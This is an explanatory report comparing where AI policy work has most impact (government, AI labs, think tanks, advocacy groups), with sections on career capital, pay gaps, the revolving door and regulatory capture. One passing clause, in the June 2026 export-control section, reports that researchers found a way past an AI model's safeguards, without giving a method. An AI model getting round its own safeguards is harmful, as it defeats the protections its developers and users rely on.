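# Where AI policy work does most good: government, AI labs, think tanks or advocacy

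## The four places to work on AI policy and how their impact is compared

AI policy is the set of laws, official decisions and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Someone who wants to influence it can work for a government, an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), a think tank or an advocacy group. These employers recruit many of the same people. Dean Ball, for example, was the main staff drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 while he worked at the White House. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June 2026 he explained on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) why he was moving to a lab.

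People who advise on AI policy careers disagree about where an additional capable person would change the most. Some of the disagreement is about how each employer works. Some arises because "impact" can mean either the power of a job or the difference a particular person makes by taking it, and a job can rank high on one and low on the other.

The employers differ in the kind of power they hold. Formal power is legal authority to make rules, spend public money or compel action. Informal power is influence over the people with that authority, through advice, research, coordination or public pressure. *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide by 80,000 Hours, uses this distinction throughout. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find how money and careers can do the most good.

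### Government

Congress writes US federal law and sets a budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. Federal agencies turn the laws into working rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls which advanced AI chips American firms may sell abroad, and the Federal Trade Commission investigates companies for deceptive claims about AI products. The White House has only about 2,000 staff to oversee an executive branch of about three million people. The president can sign executive orders, but the offices around the president cannot make law. Aides in those offices work close to the president's formal power, but their own influence is largely informal and comes mostly from setting priorities and brokering compromises between agencies.

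States also have formal power, though Congress can override their AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York followed with its RAISE Act.

A few public bodies specialise in advanced AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates American and foreign models and develops testing methods with industry. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

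The US executive branch has about 4,000 political appointees, whom the elected leadership chooses and who usually leave with it. Civil servants are career officials who stay when the government changes. Both must carry out the sitting administration's policy. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review, rates appointees' posts as more influential because appointees set direction while civil servants carry it out. The review also holds that difficulty in carrying out policy (drafting language that survives, getting agencies to agree) often limits progress more than a lack of good ideas does. If so, the appointees' advantage is less clear, since civil servants do much of that work.

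Staff in Congress answer directly to politicians. A personal staffer works for one member and covers whatever issues that member handles, while committee staff concentrate on their committee's subjects and write more of the bills. Almost all of these jobs are partisan, and staff can lose them after an election.

### Fellows and staff on loan

Some people who work in US government offices are paid by outside organizations, for example through fellowships. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon pays salary and benefits, while the host office supervises and directs the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. TechCongress runs a similar program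 for Congress alone. It pays fellows a stipend, and they report to a senior staffer such as a chief of staff, according to TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

The other route is an IPA assignment, a loan of staff to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The person keeps their job at a university, nonprofit or state government while working for the agency for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. The split of costs is negotiable, and the agency can pay all, some or none of them, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the US government's personnel office. The National Science Foundation, for example, asks the home institution to pay at least 15% of salary and benefits, according to ODNI's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Detailee*, a page from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

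A think tank can qualify to lend staff this way, but a commercial AI lab cannot. The regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), allows a nonprofit to take part only if its principal functions include providing advice, research or similar services to governments or universities, and it has no category for ordinary companies.

Assignees are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, and their agreement should guarantee a return to their old job or a similar one. They can lead projects, and some have held senior posts, but they cannot rate or discipline federal employees. In *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of the practice, Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, and that President Biden's National AI Director was also an assignee.

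### Labs, think tanks and advocacy groups

A lab decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and its policy staff can influence those decisions. A 2023 career review by 80,000 Hours describes their work as modelling threats, developing and testing internal safeguards, building agreement on good practice across the industry, and dealing with officials. These staff answer to company executives, who have a product to sell, and the lab has no legal authority over anyone outside it.

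The title "policy team" can cover different jobs. At OpenAI, the Global Affairs group under Chris Lehane handles lobbying. Ball's new team is separate, and its job is to look six to twelve months ahead and advise the company's leaders. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the most important decisions will increasingly be about how a lab uses its own models internally, before public release and so before many regulations apply. If so, an outsider would learn of these decisions too late to affect them. Ball also remains free to publish independent opinions, which is not standard for company staff.

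Think tanks and advocacy groups have only informal power. Think tanks produce research and proposals, try to get them to the right officials at the right time, and supply new administrations with appointees. Advocacy groups lean more towards lobbying, such as getting voters to call their senators. US tax law draws a rough line between the two. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities, which can take tax-deductible donations but face strict limits on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby far more, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. Many organisations run both kinds of entity. Staff at think tanks and advocacy groups answer to directors and boards, and in practice also to donors.

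### Marginal impact

The marginal impact of taking a job is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened had someone else, or no one, held it. It depends on how much power the post has, how much discretion its holder has, who would otherwise hold it, and what it leads to. As a rough formula:

marginal impact = power × discretion × (1 − replacement) + later effects

Here "discretion" is the share of the post's decisions that the holder can influence, and "replacement" is the fraction of the holder's good results that the next-best candidate would also have achieved.

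Suppose an engineer has two job offers, whose impact we can compare with made-up numbers. The first is a White House post that handles decisions worth 100 points. The administration has already settled most of them, so whoever holds the post can influence only a tenth, or 10 points. The runner-up is excellent and would achieve 90% as much, so the engineer adds 1 point by taking the job. The second is a staff job on a state legislature's technology committee, where the decisions are worth only 20 points. The legislators know little about AI and rely on their staff, so whoever holds the job can influence half, again 10 points. The runner-up would achieve 40% as much, so the engineer adds 6 points. The state job therefore has six times the marginal impact, although its decisions are worth a fifth as much.

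Later effects could reverse the order if the White House job led to something worth more than 5 extra points. The sum should also include any good the runner-up for the White House post does elsewhere. If the runner-up would have done better than the engineer, "replacement" is above 1 and the first part of the formula is negative.

None of these quantities is easy to measure. To estimate power, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of officials, and got $425 million per political appointee and $700,000 per federal employee. The first figure doesn't match the article's budget of $1.2 trillion, which comes to $300 million for each of 4,000 appointees. A more important problem, which the article warns about, is that the method counts the same dollar once for the appointee and again for everyone below.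 The result is also an average, which doesn't show what would change if a different person held the post.

The most useful account of how much discretion AI policy jobs allow is Miles Brundage's *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI. He groups industry with government, and academia with civil society. Staff in industry and government see the newest technology or the legislation under consideration, but they have less say over what they work on and find it harder to publish. People in academia and civil society can criticise freely and look more impartial, but they have less money and worse information.

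Brundage also had the anecdotal impression that AI policy research had too many junior applicants per job and too few senior people who could work unsupervised. If so, junior researchers would be easier to replace than senior ones, whichever employer they chose. 80,000 Hours thought government posts drew weaker competition than equally influential ones in industry, because many people prefer industry's pay and freedom. But it acknowledged that it did not know how much better someone concerned about AI's long-term effects would decide than a typical talented official. If the difference is very small, such a person would add little even in a powerful post.

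### Career capital and policy windows

How much a job helps someone get later jobs depends mostly on the career capital it builds, meaning skills, contacts, credentials and reputation. According to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, three years as a congressional staffer often signal more practical know-how than three years at a think tank. Some jobs also limit later options, since people who have worked for one party can be shut out while the other is in power. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, though many might have done so anyway. IPA assignments are deliberately a weaker route to later jobs, because OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts.

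Impact also depends on timing. A policy window is a short period in which a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. Hardly anyone has time to train once a window opens. When COVID-19 arrived, governments turned to people who had already spent years on biosecurity.

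The two ideas conflict because career capital takes years to build and the main decisions may be made sooner. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI's public timeline projects a fully autonomous AI researcher in March 2028. A student who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 would graduate after that. For people who expect the main decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests shorter degrees, fellowships and congressional jobs. It thinks newcomers more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

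### How the debate arose

Brundage had written an earlier 80,000 Hours *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which presented policy as relatively neglected compared with technical safety research. Niel Bowerman's *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019), the original version of *Working in US AI policy*, developed the argument about where to work. It called such careers "high-risk, high-reward" and said there was room for hundreds of people. It estimated that at least 20 senior posts should go to people who understand advanced AI and that a typical entrant has perhaps a 10% chance of reaching one, so about 200 people should try. When 80,000 Hours announced the article, it said the evidence came mainly from conversations, including three with senior officials, three with federal employees in science and technology and three with congressional staffers. It did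 not list anyone who had tried to gain influence in government and given up.

The July 2023 version of the article also argued that a policy job at a top AI lab was probably a better start than a similarly senior one in Washington, because labs mattered more to AI development in the near term, they had fewer senior people, and moving from a lab into government would be fairly easy. The November 2025 guide does not include labs among its five kinds of promising institution, which are the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. A follow-up in February 2026 was titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter*.

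These career advisers belong to the safety community, the researchers, funders and policy staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They do not all agree. *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay on a forum popular in that community, argues that the community overrates open letters and press work and neglects quiet work inside ministries and international bodies.

Other writers focus on reforming government capacity. Cui and colleagues are concerned less with any one career than with the state's lack of experts, and they defend staff loans because, they say, the alternative is sometimes "not governing at all". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) calls for governments to build up their abilities now and avoid heavy regulation in the short term. Lab staff such as Ball, and Brundage when he was at OpenAI, stress how much only insiders can see.

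Critics of industry influence distrust that closeness. In 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of IPA assignments after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund government jobs. Critics of the safety community similarly worry that its donors and fellows bring one movement's view of AI risk into offices that are supposed to serve everyone.

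## Influence inside government, its limits and the case for working outside

The 2026 review of US government careers by 80,000 Hours rests its case for government on four claims:

1. The federal government is likely to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over the leading labs and key parts of the chip supply chain.
2. Carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one.
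3. Decision makers defer to people with expertise, so even fairly junior staff can make a big difference.
4. Policy windows open and close quickly, and people already in government can act while one is open.

All four could be true and still not help a particular employee. Authority at the top of government does little for a staff member nobody consults, and someone who lost their job the year before a policy window opened can't use it.

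### Who used the government's authority in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, Fortune (2026) reported, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, and it needed no new law to do so. It allowed a partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later.

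This is a very clear demonstration of formal power, but very few people exercised it. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, traced the order to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The president agreed that this was a problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's point of contact, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that reached Anthropic just after 5 p.m. that Friday. Anthropic argued in calls that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things, but it didn't persuade the officials. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another motive, the fear that China could study or copy Mythos.

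Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review, in which other agencies comment on a draft. He said the law didn't require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed the people running AI policy that month. Most were cabinet secretaries or heads of offices, and the exception was Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council. Staff may have had more say than the list suggests, since a Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that security experts inside government were among those who were alarmed. Still, the most influential outsider in the story was a chief executive who could reach the Treasury Secretary, and it is hard to see where another capable civil servant would have changed the result.

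### What Dean Ball could and couldn't do

Dean Ball's time at the White House is a better test of what staff can do. He joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and left in August, according to MeriTalk. The office had 25 or 30 people, no budget to hand out and no power to give agencies orders. Yet Ball had a great deal of influence over the AI Action Plan, which had 90 or more recommendations, because he "held the pen". When agencies asked for conflicting changes, he decided between them.

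He also designed the consultation. He explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he didn't want the whole government commenting on everything, so he sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. This led to roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. He found that job titles below the top rank hardly mattered. People got into meetings because others expected them to say something useful, and few officials had settled ideas about AI.

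That supports the claim that decision makers defer to staff they trust, though Ball was a senior adviser who had already made his name writing about AI policy. He was also lucky, because Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in late May and nearly everything to do with AI passed to Ball by default.

His account also supports the claim about implementation. The plan was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April. Persuading agencies took the next two and a half months, and Ball expected carrying out the plan to be harder still. But he left before most of that work began, partly because he thought he wasn't the right person for it. Someone can understand how AI models work without knowing how to get an intelligence agency to do something, and he advised hiring people the agencies already trusted. So if implementation is the bottleneck, government may most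 need experienced officials who learn some AI, rather than AI specialists who are new to Washington.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball recalled having 20 or 30 minutes for a typical inquiry on his first day and five at most by the end of his first month. The inquiries ranged from a speech in Indonesia to $27 million that a department needed to spend within three months. He compared the White House staffer to a man clinging to the hull of an enormous ship and trying to cut his way in with a butter knife.

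Staff also have to serve the president's agenda. Before hiring Ball, the White House personnel office tested whether he could predict what position the president would take on an issue and argue convincingly for that prediction. Ball shared much of that agenda, so the requirement did not constrain him much. Someone who took the same job to slow AI development would have had far less discretion, and so a smaller marginal impact, however good they were at the work.

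### Slow procedure, dismissals and departures

Procedure slows staff more than it slows their superiors. Ball spent ten weeks getting agencies to agree to a document that could not bind them, while Lutnick's order took effect within a day. According to the 80,000 Hours guide to US institutions, stand-alone bills rarely pass Congress, and most changes have to be attached to must-pass legislation such as the annual defence bill. But congressional staff get broad responsibilities early and can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. State legislatures have less expertise and often move faster. The claim that junior people matter fits Congress and state legislatures much better than a large federal agency.

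In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes so long. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of career capital from elsewhere.

Even those who get in may not stay until a policy window opens. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a hiring surge for people with AI skills, and by the following April a federal task force projected 750 hires by September 2025. Mass dismissals and resignations in 2025 then cut the federal workforce by about 250,000. Agencies can dismiss new employees far more easily during their probationary period, and many of the AI hires were still in theirs, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). (DOGE was the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led.)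 The article doesn't give the number of AI staff who lost their jobs. The cuts also removed experienced technologists who had spent years persuading agencies to modernise.

CAISI, the federal AI testing office, had a different problem. It had staff with the right expertise in place when the administration became alarmed about frontier models in 2026. But an executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. That month Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he asked two White House officials to let CAISI's research appear, following reports that the office had been told to stop publishing its test results.

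CAISI's leadership was also unstable. The administration dismissed Collin Burns within days of hiring him, and his replacement, Chris Fall, became director in April and resigned in July. Fall's resignation alone is weak evidence of instability, because a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, reported that there was still no permanent director in early November. By then the office had a new name, which replaced "AI" with the president's preferred "Super Intelligence", and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.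 Some people thought this might bring it more prominence and money, and others feared for its independence.

### The risk of doing harm

Government work also carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance work, according to the 80,000 Hours review, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. Someone who means well might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss. They might also reassure people that the government is managing a risk when it isn't, or block a technology that would have done a lot of good.

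The review's example is the opioid crisis. Voters wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was becoming the bigger killer. Deaths kept rising until 2022. The staff who worked on those laws could have done their jobs well and still not have solved the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that people in AI policy may never find out whether a policy they helped pass did any good.

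### Working at a lab

The main argument for joining a lab is that labs make many of the important decisions themselves. 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of lab jobs says that labs often lack the staff to write good internal policies, such as rules for testing models, or to work out what they should ask governments for. A good employee can also become part of an organisation's "conscience", and can complain, resign or blow the whistle if something goes badly wrong. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Ball called the frontier lab a new kind of institution that is still taking shape, and said he was joining to help shape it.

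The review doesn't straightforwardly recommend working at a lab. It says that anyone below the senior ranks probably won't influence many specific decisions. Some of the experts consulted for it warned that people take on the views of those around them without hearing an argument they would have accepted beforehand. A careless or unlucky lab could also cause the catastrophe that its safety-minded staff joined to prevent. When 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable, 11 replied, and they disagreed. One reader compared working at a lab to working for an oil company and urged people to apply pressure from outside. The review's defender answered that a careful lab might greatly reduce the danger, which nobody would say of an oil company. Which of them is right depends on whether the lab is careful,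 and the review says this is hard for outsiders to judge.

Much of the labs' recent political hiring has been for different work. In October 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to run a "presidential engagement" program for the 2028 election. The job includes offering candidates in both parties education on AI policy and preparing Anthropic's executives to talk to them. The new team will also run the company's political funding. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, that he saw the effort as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Anthropic says in the advertisement that it wants candidates to understand the case for governing AI well, and it could have both aims.

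OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy. It is trying to get large states to adopt similar rules that would amount to a national standard, and it has already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. Lab policy staff can therefore affect legislation, but they do it on the company's behalf, and anyone who disagrees with the company's position has little room to pursue their own.

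Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned for a similar reason. In an essay published in October 2024, he said he wanted to work on industry-wide problems, publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He added that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. He planned to do policy research and advocacy at a nonprofit.

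Ball reached the opposite conclusion less than two years later, though he had secured the freedom to publish that Brundage had lacked. But in July 2026 a senior Trump administration official and a key adviser publicly attacked Ball's views on regulation, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the row could complicate OpenAI's relations with the government. A company that pays for independent opinions may stop tolerating them if they harm its interests.

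### Working at a think tank

Think tanks give people time to develop ideas. Ball did most of the research behind the Action Plan before he entered government, and he came to think that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, so people have to arrive with them "fully baked". If that's generally true, some of what insiders achieve comes from work they did before they entered government, or from the work of outsiders.

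Ideas from think tanks have sometimes mattered a great deal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities helped develop a system in which infant formula makers bid for contracts with a federal nutrition program, and the Agriculture Department has estimated the savings at $1.8 billion a year.

The drawback of working outside government is that somebody with formal power has to listen. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, judged that if success means getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time". 80,000 Hours quotes him in its guide and calls think tanks' impact "lumpy". A researcher might spend years on a proposal and then find that the one official who cared about it has left. In AI policy this happens quickly. By June 2026, David Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day work on the administration's AI agenda, and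 Sriram Krishnan, its other main architect, was about to leave.

### Working for an advocacy group

Jason Green-Lowe thought the safety community had put too much effort into research. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, and in a 2025 series of online essays he estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, a ratio he called backwards. He argued that papers alone don't change a lab's incentives, and that many sensible proposals had nobody to turn them into bills and push for them. He had a stake in the question, since his group was running out of money and he was appealing for donations, but his point about unused proposals is fair.

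But it assumes that the proposals are ready. Ball's experience suggests that many aren't. He left parts of the Action Plan vague because the ideas needed more work and there was no time to do it in the White House. More advocates would not have filled those gaps. Advocacy also carries the greatest risk of politicising AI safety, because a clumsy campaign can alienate allies the cause needs later. This suggests that the advocates worth adding are those who can draft a workable bill and find the votes for it, though it doesn't show that three to one is the right ratio.

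California's SB 53 is the best example of that kind of work. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to draft it, recruiting supporters and lobbying for it, while a legislator introduces it. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced. The first two groups had also sponsored SB 1047, a stricter Wiener bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency from AI developers. SB 53 followed that approach, and he signed it a year after the veto.

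The sponsors deserve some of the credit, because they kept going after a defeat and had a narrower bill under way when the governor became willing to sign one. Their share is harder to judge, because Wiener, the experts and the labs also shaped the result, and OpenAI influenced the law in a way the sponsors might not have chosen.

### What outsiders tell regulators

People outside government can also try to influence it by answering its requests for comment. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite and consider written comments from the public. Critics worry that this favours industry, which has the money and expertise to overwhelm officials with technical material, a problem known as information capture.

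Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this by examining the evidence that commenters cite. They selected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from 10 federal agencies, that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the citations and help sort the sources, then compared different kinds of commenter, holding comment length constant.

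Comments from businesses had fewer citations than comments of the same length from every other group except individuals. Those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review, and this share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis accounted for 55% of it. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

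Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options presented to officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. The data don't fully support these labels, because the researchers counted citations and did not record which policies each comment supported. An advocacy group can cite forty sources in support of a single demand, so a high count doesn't show that it offered officials more options.

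They also had no measure of whether the comments changed anything. In earlier research they discuss, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that submits a thinly sourced comment can still have influence. Amazon, for example, didn't need a footnoted submission in June 2026 because Jassy could speak to the White House directly.

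For people without that kind of access, a good comment can still be worth writing. The request for comments on the AI Action Plan drew just over 10,000, and Ball told Statecraft that a small number were extremely useful. The ones he singled out made specific, practical proposals about power for data centres, which helped him learn a subject he had to write about. Groups representing dairy farmers also gave him a view of AI he said he would never have thought of. He wanted to add a section on agriculture, but he wasn't confident enough in any one proposal, and the plan came out without one.

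## The pay gap, the revolving door and regulatory capture

Someone who chooses a government job over one at a lab usually gives up a lot of money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared base salaries at the EU AI Office, UK AISI, the labs' European offices and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

| Employer | Technical roles | Policy roles |
|---|---|---|
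| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $49,000–74,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | – |
| AI labs, European offices | $241,000–422,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

The labs' pay range for policy jobs includes legal staff. Legal staff at UK AISI earn between $58,000 and $101,000. Some technical jobs at the labs pay more than $724,000. None of these figures includes equity.

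The figures for the two public bodies come from official pay scales. The lab figures are less reliable, because they come from salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, and they cover Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR is in California, where technical pay is higher, so its range isn't a fair comparison with the European ones.

The US federal personnel office's 2026 pay tables set a limit of $197,200 a year for most civil servants and $228,000 for senior executives. The senior executive limit was $212,100 when agencies were first appointing chief AI officers. Axios noted at the time that even the lowest salary for that job on Glassdoor was higher, at $223,184.

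### What the gap does to government hiring

At the midpoints of the salary ranges, a policy specialist in London with offers from UK AISI and a lab would earn $61,500 at AISI and $244,500, about four times as much, at the lab. The difference is $183,000 a year before tax and equity, or $366,000 over two years. The gap is probably smaller for a newcomer, because the AISI figures are starting salaries and the lab figures are averages that include experienced staff. Even so, the bottom of the labs' range is 2.7 times the top of AISI's.

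The specialist could also take the lab job, live on AISI's salary and give the rest to a think tank. Ignoring tax and overheads, the donation would pay for almost three more people at that salary. This favours the lab job, but only for someone who would actually give the money away.

Gardhouse and colleagues call pay a major barrier to recruitment at the EU AI Office, along with slow hiring, the Commission's rigid employment rules and pressure to balance nationalities. The office had 125 staff in late 2025 against a target of 140. Pay is a better explanation for technical jobs, where the bottom of UK AISI's range is above the top of the EU's, than for policy jobs, where the EU pays more. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by most accounts the British and American institutes had hired able experts who accepted government pay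 and slow hiring for the sake of public service.

Low pay could also be a reason to apply for a government job. If it drives away strong candidates, a good recruit will be harder to replace. Suppose the runner-up for a lab job would achieve 90% as much as the best candidate, and the runner-up for a government job only 50% as much. If the two jobs have equal power and discretion, hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up adds five times as much in government.

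Both arguments depend on low pay reducing the number of good applicants. If committed people apply anyway, as Ball's remark suggests, government isn't short of talent and a good recruit is easy to replace. Low pay is least likely to have this effect on junior posts, which Brundage thought had too many applicants, and most likely to have it on senior technical ones. Settling the question would require knowing how much worse the second-choice candidates are, which can't be worked out from salary ranges.

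The pay gap also gives officials a strong reason to move to industry later. Critics worry about how that prospect affects their conduct in office.

### Revolving door, conflict of interest and capture

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industry it oversees, in either direction. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. A conflict of interest exists when someone with a public duty also has a private interest that could sway them, even if it never does. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which policy serves an industry or other special interest at the public's expense. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's views without striking any bargain, because they spend time with its people, admire them or rely on them for information.

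Paul Christiano's case shows that people can move between AI labs and government without regulatory capture. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became a senior technical adviser at CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, a move that Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) linked to growing alarm about safety among AI leaders. He kept his CAISI post, which created an obvious conflict of interest. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he agreed to address this by staying out of all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations at CAISI. This protects CAISI's decisions, but the office loses his help with the evaluations he had been working on. Nothing in the arrangement shows that OpenAI has captured CAISI.

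Definitions of regulatory capture vary. Ernesto Dal Bó, an economist quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it as the process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that standard, almost any successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying for a good law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which industry takes over regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Critics usually mean something like this, but this kind of capture is harder to prove because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

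### Do officials go easy on future employers?

An official who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on the companies that could offer one. But the official might instead be tough on them to demonstrate skill, since a company in trouble wants a lawyer who can win cases.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested both ideas on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of toughness included the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher than those who didn't. The exception was Washington, where there was some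 evidence of leniency. Abler lawyers may both win more and get more job offers, so the study doesn't prove that ambition made anyone tougher. But it is hard to square with the idea that most of them were going easy on future employers.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24%, and it stayed down. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so their clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which could reflect expertise or other contacts.

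These findings are compatible, because one is about behaviour in office and the other is about what clients buy afterwards. The lobbyist study is probably the better guide to lab staff who deal with government. The SEC lawyers' toughness was visible in court records, whereas an AI official who spends a year getting agencies to agree on a document has much less to show a future employer. AI law has produced too few enforcement cases for anyone to repeat the SEC study on AI officials.

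### Former Biden officials and chief AI officers

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence on government, has compiled the most detailed list of moves into the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had 98 names when it came out on 3 August and more than 100 a week later. The group searched for senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, and checked their histories against professional biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies, lobby groups and investment firms.

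*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, lists 22 former Biden officials hired by OpenAI, 14 by Anthropic, nine by Meta and three by Palantir. More than half of the people on the list went to other employers. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that ran the government's chip subsidies, and several had worked on defence. The group argues that the companies are buying influence over the next Democratic administration, which it says shouldn't give these people senior jobs, especially in AI policy or procurement.

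The list shows that the moves are common enough to matter, but it doesn't give the total number of senior Biden officials or how many went into law, finance or universities. A hundred people would be 2.5% of the executive branch's 4,000 or so political appointees, and a higher share of senior officials, because there are fewer of them. The list also doesn't show whether anyone treated AI companies leniently while in office. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but says they could have found work outside AI or in jobs that don't involve lobbying.

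The lobbyist study also raises doubt about why the companies make these hires. People hired after January 2025 had just lost their most powerful contacts. The companies may be betting, as the watchdog thinks, that those contacts will return to power, or they may just want people who understand procurement and export controls.

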